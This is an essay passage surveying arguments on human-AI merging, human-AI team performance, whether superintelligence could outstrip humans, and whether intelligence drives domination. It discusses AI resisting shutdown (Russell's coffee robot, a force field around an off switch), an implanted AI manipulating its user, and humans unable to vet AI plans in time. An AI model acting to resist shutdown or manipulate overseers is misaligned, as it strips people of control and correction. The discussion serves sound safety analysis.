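In Axios' *Elon Musk*, a 2018 television interview, Musk said humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small habitats, which was "one possible outcome for us". He thinks an implant would help because people output information so slowly. In 2017, according to Teslarati, he compared a person typing at 10 bits per second with a computer sending a trillion. He said a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to stop a superintelligence from acting against people's wishes, and the usefulness problem is what purpose people would still serve.

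Ten bits per second is about 100 words a minute, since ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk said that people average less than one bit per second over a whole day, because nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day of 86,400 seconds. He counted each token as one bit, which is too low, but a better count would still give only a few bits per second.

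Musk's argument about safety started with an AI that tries to please people. It would have to find out what they want, but people communicate far more slowly than the AI works. He compared this to trying to make a plant happy when the plant is "not saying a lot". If people could communicate faster, the AI could follow their wishes more closely. He thought implants might increase the rate of human communication a thousandfold, or perhaps a millionfold or more.

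On Musk's own figures, a millionfold increase would raise human output from 10 bits per second to 10 million, and a computer sending a trillion would still be 100,000 times faster. The argument therefore works only if people can communicate enough at a rate well below the computer's. For many purposes, they may already have reached that rate. Someone typing at 10 bits per second can write a 5,000-word brief in under an hour, and the hard part is usually deciding what to ask for. Musk conceded that having to squeeze an idea into a few words may help people find what matters in it, and that faster output would probably make them wordier.

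On the usefulness problem, he suggested that people might be a "source of will". He described the limbic system, an older part of the brain involved in emotion and appetite, as much less clever than the cortex, yet said the cortex spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy. Phones and computers are already a third layer that serves the other two, and an AI might become part of that layer.

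In 2024, Musk said that Neuralink "may help with AI safety" but was no panacea. He was still making the argument in September 2026. 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese news item about a television interview, reports that he put peak human output at about 100 bits per second and said that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment between people and machines.

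In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview from July, Musk expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and people to have lost control in ten, around 2036. In 2024 he had thought that people would become "some sort of futuristic cyborg" in 10 to 15 years, between 2034 and 2039. If both forecasts are right, the proposed defence will be ready at about the time people lose control, and quite possibly afterwards.

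### Altman's merge

In *The Merge*, a blog post from December 2017, Altman argued that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so he wanted people and machines to be on one team. He thought superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all going to happen unless people destroyed themselves first. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Without one, he thought people would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

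Altman assumed that an AI would want to be dominant, a premise that Ngo, for example, treated as needing a good deal of defence. Altman's remedy was a team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", but it is doubtful that merging would produce one, since belonging to one species has never stopped people from going to war with each other. An AI that did care about people's well-being would be much less dangerous even if nobody had a brain implant. In *We're not in the merge*, a reply written the same month, Hudson (2017) pointed out that Altman also assumed the machines would want to bring us with them.

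By 2025 merging was a much smaller part of Altman's thinking. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" and that at least some people would probably decide to "plug in", while many would go on living much as before. He suggested that fast brain-computer interfaces might come a year after a major breakthrough in materials science, in a decade when AI is already making discoveries very quickly. His plan for safety, which doesn't require anyone to merge, was to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

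Altman still pursued the idea. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that the company was backing a brain-computer interface start-up that Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites reports of a first funding round of about $250 million. OpenAI said it invested because such interfaces would give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. It didn't argue in the announcement that they would protect people from AI.

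In July 2026 Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk wrote much the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, also quotes an analyst, Brian Jackson, who disagreed because AI systems were still pursuing tasks that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. If Altman and Musk are right, the singularity has begun while hardly anyone is connected to a machine.

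### Phones as the beginning of the merge

Merging has already begun if using a phone counts. Altman wrote in 2017 that the merge was "a few years in", because phones determine what people do, social media feeds how they feel and search engines what they think. Musk told a conference in 2016 that "We're already a cyborg", as Ricker quotes him in *Elon Musk*. This loose integration would support the case for merging only if it were evidence that a closer connection would keep people safe. Altman's examples suggest the opposite, because the influence he describes runs mainly from the machine to the person. He admitted that he had "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do".

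The policy writer Dean Ball was more optimistic. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional in early 2024, he argued that people began fusing with their tools long ago, perhaps even before writing. Writing changed how people think, because seeing a thought on paper lets them build longer chains of reasoning from it. Ball expected everyone to direct AI assistants equivalent to a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. He thought people would need a closer fusion with machines to stay in control of such a world.

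Ball expected that noninvasive devices might be enough, and listed medical, regulatory, economic and security reasons to prefer them to implants. Headphones already filter what their wearer hears, and Apple's headset rebuilds what its wearer sees. The missing part is an adequate way to read the brain from outside. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, is cheap and portable, but its signal is coarse and contains little from deeper regions. He answered that AI is very good at extracting meaning from poor signals, for example when it detects a respiratory disease from a single cough.

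In his example, someone has an essay in mind, and the AI detects connections between ideas that the person has not yet put into words, turns them into a prompt, and produces the essay within seconds. This needs no surgery, and it gets around Musk's problem of slow output because the person has to express much less. But the poorer the signal, the more the AI has to fill in from its own model of the user. If the person reads the finished essay and thinks "yes, that's what I meant", it may be hard for anyone to tell whether that is true. Ball said we have "no idea" whether such devices would let people keep pace with AI, but that people might lose their primacy if they didn't try.

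### Whether people still add anything

A 2017 article in The Conversation objected that people might be useful to a combined system at first, while machines were bad at some things, but that there would be less reason to include them as the machines improved. Chess is the best-known test. Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, played a match in 1998 in which both players could consult a computer, much as Vinge had proposed five years earlier. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month before. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he recalled that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

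In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat the strongest chess machines. The winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once and were good at deciding which to trust. Computers could already beat nearly every grandmaster by then, so people were still contributing something years after machines had overtaken them.

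It didn't last, because programs became so strong that a person who overrules one at normal playing speed usually makes the move worse. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games are now draws. Some of those players may still contribute something, but it hardly ever affects the result.

Chess is only one game, and an unusually tidy one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, but on average it scored a little under a quarter of a standard deviation below whichever of the two was better alone (effect size −0.23).

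Adding the AI helped when people were better than it at the task, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. This pattern matters more for the merge than the average does. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved a decision, such as spotting a fake review. Tasks that involved creating something looked more promising, though there were far fewer of them. Most participants had little practice with the systems, so people who had worked with an AI for years might do better. But they would also be working with a much better AI than the ones in these experiments, which would leave less for them to correct.

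Later experiments with language models fit the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made little difference. The doctors who had it got a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, even though GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

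*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, comes closer to Musk's concern about communication. They gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems. Given the descriptions directly, language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who didn't use them. Communication between people and the models clearly went wrong. People often left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered, and typing faster wouldn't have told them. A model that asked better questions might have helped more than an implant.

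### How much people slow the machine down

Even a person who never makes the result worse can still hold the machine up. Suppose a person does a share *h* of the work at human speed, and the machine does the rest *k* times faster. If each has to wait for the other, then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If a project would take a person 1,000 hours and the person keeps 5 per cent of the work, that part still takes 50 hours. A machine 1,000 times faster does the other 950 hours' worth in 57 minutes and is idle the rest of the time. Together they finish about 20 times faster than the person would alone, while the machine alone would finish 1,000 times faster.

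| Share of work left to the person | Team's speed-up if the machine is 1,000 times faster | Team's speed-up if the machine is 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a person still does 5 per cent of the work, making the machine another thousand times faster barely speeds up the team, while a rival who leaves people out gets the full benefit.

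A better interface gives only a limited gain. Suppose the person spends half of their 50 hours typing and reading, and an implant makes that part instant. The person still has to think for 25 hours, so the team is about 39 times faster than a person alone, up from 20. For the team to reach even half the machine's speed, the person would have to do their whole share, including the thinking, about 48 times faster. niplav similarly argues that an interface multiplies what people can do by some fixed factor, and that the AI cancels the gain once it improves by the same factor.

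One reply is that people needn't take part in every step. Licklider wanted them to set the goals, and Musk's "source of will" has much the same job. If someone spends one hour of the 1,000 saying what they want, the team can reach half the machine's speed, and if the machine can start on the next project in the meantime, it may lose no time. Company directors likewise do a tiny fraction of the company's work, and the company wouldn't run better if they approved every invoice.

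This is a good reply to the arithmetic, but it weakens the case for an implant. A person who gives instructions once an hour can type them. That person also checks very little of what the machine does, so a lot depends on whether it interprets the instructions correctly and follows them. A company director can rely on auditors, courts and employees who mostly share ordinary human motives. Ball, who also compared the future AI user to the head of a company, expected the user's AI systems to interact in ways that "may well escape our detailed understanding".

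### Whether a connection gives control

In *Human Compatible*, Russell objects that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He would rather build machines that defer to people. Altman partly answers this in his essay when he writes that the development of AI "probably cannot be stopped". But Russell's proposal only requires developers to change what they build, and the surgery is worth having only if it would protect people.

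Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted by a commenter on niplav's essay, doubted that connecting an AI to a brain would make it safe. The AI would already have to be safe to connect to, and anyone who had such an AI wouldn't need the connection. If the AI isn't safe, the connection may make things worse. niplav argues that an AI with its own goals has a reason to get rid of a person who can interfere with them. An implant that sends signals into the brain would also give the AI a new way to influence that person. People have long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but none at resisting it through their neurons. An implant that only reads the brain would avoid this danger, but it would do little more than let the person enter information into a computer faster.

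People who favour merging reply that this treats the AI as separate from us. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if AI became part of us, its motives might be tied to ours more firmly than programming could tie them. Strad also asks, without answering, whether being connected to a superintelligence would give us full control of it. Musk's account of the limbic system comes closest to explaining how it could, because in that account a cleverer system serves a simpler one.

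The comparison isn't very reassuring. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together and neither can survive without the other, but an AI in a data centre can outlive its user. The cortex also sometimes overrides the limbic system. Later in the same interview, Musk complained that engineers keep unnecessary parts in a design because they remember the pain of once removing something they needed. He makes his own engineers remove more than feels comfortable, and called this "a cortical override to a limbic instinct". A superintelligent third layer might also find good reasons to override the two below it.

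Despite these objections, a fast interface could still be a real help with an AI that already defers to people. The kind of AI Russell wants, which learns people's wishes by watching them, could learn more from a person whose brain it could also read. niplav adds that a connected person might be able to follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice a bad plan early. After going through the arguments, niplav valued research on interfaces about one and a half times as highly as before, but still thought other work on alignment was worth much more.

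The philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether a person who merged with AI would still exist to control anything. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that someone who replaces enough of their brain with AI components may cease to exist, even if the resulting being remembers their life and insists that all is well. She is also less confident than Chalmers that microchips could support consciousness. Her objection applies mainly to replacing brain tissue, since a person who only adds a device keeps their whole brain. But de Garis pointed out that the device might soon be doing nearly all the thinking.

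The most hostile critic in 2026 was the philosopher Émile Torres, who argued in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* that merging to avoid human extinction would itself be extinction. Altman had told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that "the full-on-crazy version of the merge" was uploading, and that he would love it. Torres replied that uploaded minds would be a different species from *Homo sapiens*.

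This depends on what someone wants to preserve. Universal uploading would end the biological species, however well it went. But if the aim is to preserve particular people and what they care about, the name of the species doesn't matter, and the question is whether a person survives the process, as Chalmers asks. Torres also reads more into Altman's essay than Altman wrote. The essay mentions electrodes and close friendship with a chatbot, but not uploading. Torres says that, according to Altman, AI and the people who had merged with it would enslave everyone else. But Altman was describing versions without a merge, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

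*The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) raises the stronger question of who would own the computers. Torres expects the billionaires who control superintelligence to keep everyone else out. Musk told Axios that Neuralink's purpose was the opposite, to prevent governments and large corporations from monopolising digital intelligence. But an implant connects its user to an AI that some company runs, and that company can change the model or raise the price. Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available, which would help with the price but wouldn't give the user any say over the model.

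Torres agrees with Altman that the merge has begun, but thinks people should resist it. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. This doesn't measure how many students had done so, since many could have been thinking of the same person. Torres also claims that such students might experience the sudden loss of AI as "a serious if reversible form of brain damage". People who depend on a system that much can't easily switch it off, even if they are legally free to.

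Ball wanted people to have the right to refuse the merge, and his greatest worry was that refusing might not be possible. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that people would resist brain chips for a while, as they did smartphones, and then give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). He may well be right, but in his account people get the chip because a colleague has one, which they would do whether or not it protected anybody from AI.

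## From 2017: whether the gap between chimpanzees and humans can be repeated

Musk and Altman wanted people to merge with machines because they expected machines to pull far ahead of humans, much as humans pulled ahead of other apes. Several writers doubt that such a gap can open again. They dispute how far a superintelligence's abilities could exceed people's, not how it would treat people.

### Kelly's objection to a ladder of intelligence

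In *The AI Cargo Cult*, a WIRED essay, Kevin Kelly (2017) called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He sees intelligence as a mixture of many abilities, and nobody has a measure that would rank a parrot, an octopus, a horse and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Calculators already beat people at arithmetic, and search engines beat them at storing text. Kelly expected many more kinds of artificial mind, each better than people at some things. He didn't expect any of them to be better at everything, because engineers who improve a design in one respect usually have to give something up in another.

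Kelly is right that intelligence has no obvious scale, which is awkward for Chalmers's definition of superintelligence because its unit is the distance between a mouse and a human. But the species comparison doesn't need a scale. If one system is better than another at designing weapons, running companies and persuading voters, we can guess which will get its way without deciding how much each skill counts. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree with Kelly that any single score for intelligence would be arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. A machine with a broad enough advantage could decide what happens to people even if it were worse than them at some things, just as people can fell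 a squirrel's tree despite the squirrel's memory.

The trade-offs Kelly describes are real, but a general-purpose machine can avoid many of them by running specialist programs when needed, just as people use calculators.

### Vinding's step from zero to one

Magnus Vinding's essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) grants that humans are cleverer than chimpanzees, but argues that most of the difference lies outside the individual brain. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people and can apparently beat them at some video games. Individual humans stand out because they learn language, learn readily from others and cooperate within their group. Over thousands of years, these traits produced a language of symbols for complex ideas and technology that each generation improves, both of which chimpanzees lack entirely.

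Vinding calls both steps from zero to one. Before physics existed, nobody could calculate where a planet would be next year. Now that people can, a cleverer mind could only make the prediction somewhat more accurate. Biology likewise went from no theory of evolution to a detailed one, and that can happen only once. A superintelligence could improve on human science and technology, but on this view the improvement couldn't be as large as the step from having none to having what humans have now.

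The same reasoning applies to whether people could understand a superintelligence. Vinding quotes Hanson's answer to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people think abstractly and have whole sciences about minds. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who says that even for a computer the size of a solar system, he could work out the limits on its computing from physics and use game theory to describe how programs inside it would compete.

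No chimpanzee could do these things, so the comparison with chimpanzees does exaggerate. However, Naam's examples are about limits and general tendencies. We can use the speed of light to work out how soon a message from another star could arrive, but not what it will contain. Someone deciding whether to approve a machine's plan needs to understand that particular plan.

Vinding also uses chess to question Yudkowsky's picture of human ability as a dot on a much longer scale. In the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, an early beginner has a rating of about 300, and the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Estimates put the best possible player at around 3600. The gap between the beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and the best possible player. Computers needed more than four decades to go from beating novices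 to beating the world champion, and by the end they had a million times more computing power than at the start.

So the human range is wide, at least in chess, and the best players are fairly near the maximum possible. But Carlsen, 700 points below the perfect player, would score only about 1.5 per cent against it. Kelly asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence, and chess suggests that even being close to the maximum would help little against an opponent who had reached it.

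### What a human without culture could do

Carlsmith's example of an uneducated human, who might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, supports Vinding's account. A forum discussion, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, adds evidence from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. European explorers died in places where hunter-gatherers lived well, because they hadn't learned the local techniques. Some isolated groups whose numbers fell too low lost the ability to make complex technology such as boats. The discussion also quotes David Chapman, who points out that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Their power started to grow quickly only a few thousand years ago, apparently without any improvement in their brains.

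One participant concludes that the individual intelligence of a human and a chimpanzee is "virtually the same". That goes too far, since absorbing a culture takes a suitable brain, and no chimpanzee brought up among people has learned physics. But the history is evidence against expecting a machine to become powerful just because it has a better brain.

AI systems don't start without culture, though. Companies train them on much of what people have written, so a lone human in the wilderness is a poor comparison. Another participant doubted that someone with the code and computing power for a large language model in 1950 could have got it to do much, because there was no internet to train it on. This suggests that Henrich is right about the importance of culture, and that machines have already acquired it through training.

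Vinding's account of history creates another difficulty for his argument. He places the great leap between early and modern humans, who had roughly the same potential to learn. Naam says that people from before the leap would have been "totally incapable of understanding our lives today". If so, a huge gap opened mainly through accumulation. Smaller differences have since been decisive too, as when people with rifles and steamships conquered people who also had language and technology, but less technology. A superintelligence might therefore gain control over humans without a new step from zero to one.

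### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch offers a more general reason to think that people could follow any machine's reasoning. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He compares them to universal computers. Given enough time and memory, a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can. Deutsch thinks something similar is true of minds that create explanations, so another mind could be better than ours only in speed and memory, and people could add more of both with technology. If he is right, no explanation is beyond humans in the way that calculus is beyond chimpanzees.

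Kelly, who is just as sceptical about superintelligence, gives a good reason not to rely on this. He accepts that all thinking is equivalent "if you ignore time", but says that time often decides whether someone lives or dies. A person could in principle understand an explanation that took ten thousand years to work through, but it would be useless to them in practice. The extra speed and memory Deutsch has in mind could close the gap, but a person who had them would be an enhanced human. Deutsch's argument is therefore most reassuring to people who expect enhancement to arrive in time.

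### Christiano on why the human rise looked sudden

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes how some people use chimpanzees to argue that AI's rise will be abrupt. Our ape-like ancestors were about as capable as chimpanzees, and within a geologically short time, humans had language, science and control of most of the world. By their reasoning, a modest improvement in an AI might have an equally dramatic effect.

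Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replied that evolution had not been selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he says that a chimpanzee's success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes made chimpanzees much better at all three. Natural selection did not favor those changes until our ancestors' circumstances began to make them useful. Chimpanzees and humans differ much less in the abilities chimpanzees are selected for.

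AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano expects somebody to build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first, because it is easier to build. AI should therefore not spend a long period as useless at science as a chimpanzee and then suddenly leap ahead.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that human progress sped up enormously once people could pass on what they learned. An animal learns far faster than its species evolves, but before culture nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Developers can already keep and copy what a neural network has learned, so a future AI has no comparable bottleneck to break through.

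Both arguments assume that developers won't overlook a simple change with large effects. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one reader grants that such changes to chimpanzees existed and says the real question is whether we should expect humans to miss the equivalent in AI. Developers might miss it because they improve what they can measure. If their tests leave out an important ability, a small change to that ability could still produce a jump.

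Christiano is also arguing about how suddenly the gap opens, and says little about how wide it will become. Even his slow takeoff is fast by ordinary standards, because he thinks an AI a little short of the most powerful kind would already transform the economy and military power. A gap that opens over ten years could end up as wide as one that opens in a week, but it would give people longer to respond, including by enhancing themselves.

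### Speed, copies, memory and quality of thought

One participant in the forum discussion thinks AI can't repeat the step from chimpanzee to human, but concedes that it could build up its own culture faster. Others list more advantages. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas an AI could copy itself in minutes or less. The copies could share goals and update each other's memories, so a discovery by one would be available to all without teaching. A system with expert knowledge of every field could also notice at once that a result in one field solved a problem in another, which may take people decades.

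One participant imagines waking up for one day a month while everyone else carries on as normal, and expects to be overwhelmed after a few such days. In that scenario, everyone else has only about thirty times as much waking time. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do nearly three years of a person's thinking every day.

Kelly calls the belief that more thinking is enough to solve most problems "thinkism". Cells grow at their own pace, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Waiting for experiments slows a machine down, as a slow human partner does, unless better thinking also reduces the number of experiments. But writing software, planning a campaign or trading shares needs little or no laboratory time, and an advantage in them could be enough to gain a lot of power.

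It is much harder to say whether a machine could have a better quality of thought, which Vinge's speeded-up dog lacked. James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), argues that nature can't produce anything much cleverer than us. He draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted human language as the eighth and last major transition in the history of life. Miles thinks that natural selection stopped making people smarter once language let them live in very large groups held together by culture.

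If that is true, it describes a limit on natural selection. Engineers can keep selecting for intelligence after natural selection no longer does. Maynard Smith's list is also awkward for Vinding because it includes sexual reproduction too, which was once entirely new and did not prevent other new things from following. Language can't be invented from nothing a second time, but there may be some other ability that humans lack as completely as chimpanzees lack algebra. Nobody has described one, but we would expect that whether it doesn't exist or we are unable to imagine it.

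### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever be above humans as neatly as the comparison suggests. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks, worse than people at others, and prone to mistakes that few humans would make. They build on Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are brilliant in some areas without ever having been generally like a person.

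Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that recognises the original will badly misidentify the altered version. Some critics conclude that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the programs respond consistently to features people can't see, and that nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack intelligence. They conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor a high score on an IQ test shows how capable a system is in general.

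They expect people to keep some strengths for as long as brains and AI systems differ in design, and think systems with uneven abilities are much more likely than one that beats us at virtually everything. That is a reasonable objection to the usual definition of superintelligence, but people's remaining strengths will protect them only if a machine needs those strengths or can't work around them. An uneven system could also become dangerous before it met anyone's definition of superintelligence, and people who were waiting for it to stop making silly mistakes might not notice.

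People might also fail to understand AI because it is strange. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that an octopus's goals are hard for us to grasp, although it is less capable than we are in most respects. They suggest that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will overlook what it is doing.

### AI mathematics in 2026 as a test of comprehension

Mathematics allows a fairly direct test of whether people can follow a mind that outperforms them, since a proof contains everything needed to check it. In early October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, verified the proof. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than the standard methods give is NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean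 that no fast method exists.

Scott Aaronson wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards this one for as long as he had known her. She found the paper "so horribly written" that she couldn't read it without AI help, and described the code at its centre as "some alien craziness". Yet by the end of the first evening, she had identified the code as the new idea and had got OpenAI's model Astra to state clearly what the central construction does, by combining claims from all over the paper.

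Later that month, *What the Machine Invented* (2026) isolated the new device. It adds random noise that almost never changes an honest answer but restricts dishonest ones enough for an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra to handle them. The strange part therefore fits into a theory people had already built. Understanding this device is still a long way from following the whole proof, whose formal version fills 475 files.

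Much of the difficulty was bad writing. William Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, noted on 18 October that most or all of the papers were hard even for experts. His colleague Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. Gasarch expected people to understand the proofs after a while. *Optimal bounds for the length and number of unit fraction representations* (2026) describes an AI paper that gives an elaborate four-section proof of one theorem, then proves another by a much simpler method. The AI apparently did not detect that the simpler method also proves the first theorem.

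Some of the proofs became readable very quickly. One of OpenAI's October results was that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would have made prime numbers behave very oddly, don't exist. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians posted simpler and simpler versions over the following weeks, until Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had a three-page version. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes a similar simplification for the Komlós conjecture, a problem about choosing plus and minus signs so that a sum of vectors stays small. Much of the heavy machinery in one proof turned out to be unnecessary, and Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary proof. Human proofs can take far longer to absorb. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen remembers spending many nights and weekends trying to understand a theorem by Ran Raz.

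The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the primes, is a harder case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it within a day, but Neal McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, says that no human has read it through. He quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge first put a written version at over 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000. Alpöge also suspected that most of it was unnecessary.

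A short version of the Riemann proof may exist. Stan Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that the shorter a proof is when written in terms of ideas people already have, the easier it is to understand. A proof that repeats the same pattern a thousand times becomes much shorter once somebody names the pattern. Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, says that as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares the approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov at chess. If so, people can understand each step, but the proof is too long for them to follow. But logicians have shown that some short theorems have no short proof, so compression won't always work.

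So far, this record fits Vinding and Deutsch's view better than the comparison with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee could not understand Barreto's three pages, however much anyone explained them. But people did much of their catching up by asking AI. Bryce Kerr, who produced another proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, told Quanta that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main ideas, fills in the details himself and asks the AI again when he gets stuck. This works well when the AI is honest or a mathematician can check its answers.

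A stronger system that ran a company or an army would be harder to check. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but no program does the same for whether a business plan is good for people. Gasarch warns that even in mathematics, someone has to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem people meant. Delay would also matter more, because experts can take a month to understand a theorem about primes without harming anyone, but people who need a month to understand each decision can't veto it in time, even if Deutsch is right that they would understand it eventually.

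## From 2019: what the treatment of animals predicts about the treatment of humans

People might understand every step of a superintelligence's plan and still suffer from it. Many writers use humans' treatment of other animals to predict how a superintelligence would treat humans.

### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, objects that this record is evidence about humans and very little about intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which has to come from elsewhere. Humans want to beat rivals and pile up resources because natural selection, a competitive process, put those goals into the same brains that reason, but engineers needn't put them into a machine. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he compared the fear of AI to a worry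 that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle.

In 2019, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. They used other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Males of both species, however, fight over mates. LeCun and Zador concluded that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

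This is decent evidence that an intelligent creature needn't want to rule others. But people do much of their harm to animals without wanting to rule them. A palm-oil company that clears an orangutan's forest isn't hostile to orangutans, just as Hawking's engineer wasn't hostile to the ants. An AI without a primate's ambition could similarly harm people because it had a use for their land.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online discussion of the article in which Russell made a sharper version of this reply. He described a robot that feels no hatred, has no survival instinct and is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the human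 alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing the button is better however small *p* is.

If there is also a penalty *c* for harming the human, pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*. The robot then presses it only if *c* is smaller than *p*, so a penalty as large as the value of the coffee always prevents it. This is roughly LeCun's answer. He compared a machine without such safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. But the penalty covers only one way of avoiding shutdown. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell replied that he wants to prevent that too.

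LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because a company full of clever people had given a very powerful system the wrong goal, while LeCun took it as proof that people can correct such mistakes. They were both right about Facebook, but the correction was possible only because the software couldn't resist it. By this stage, they disagreed about how reliably engineers can choose a machine's goals, and neither was claiming that intelligence creates a wish for power. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting this right and Russell would not.

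Russell's coffee robot has only one goal, but Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a real system may have many. Staying switched on helps with almost any single goal, but it may not help with all of a system's goals taken together, because one of them might be respect for what people want. Anyone who expects an AI to resist shutdown during a catastrophe has to assume that it cares little about human welfare or that its other goals outweigh this concern. That assumption may be true, but Russell's example doesn't establish it.

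### What tests of AI systems add

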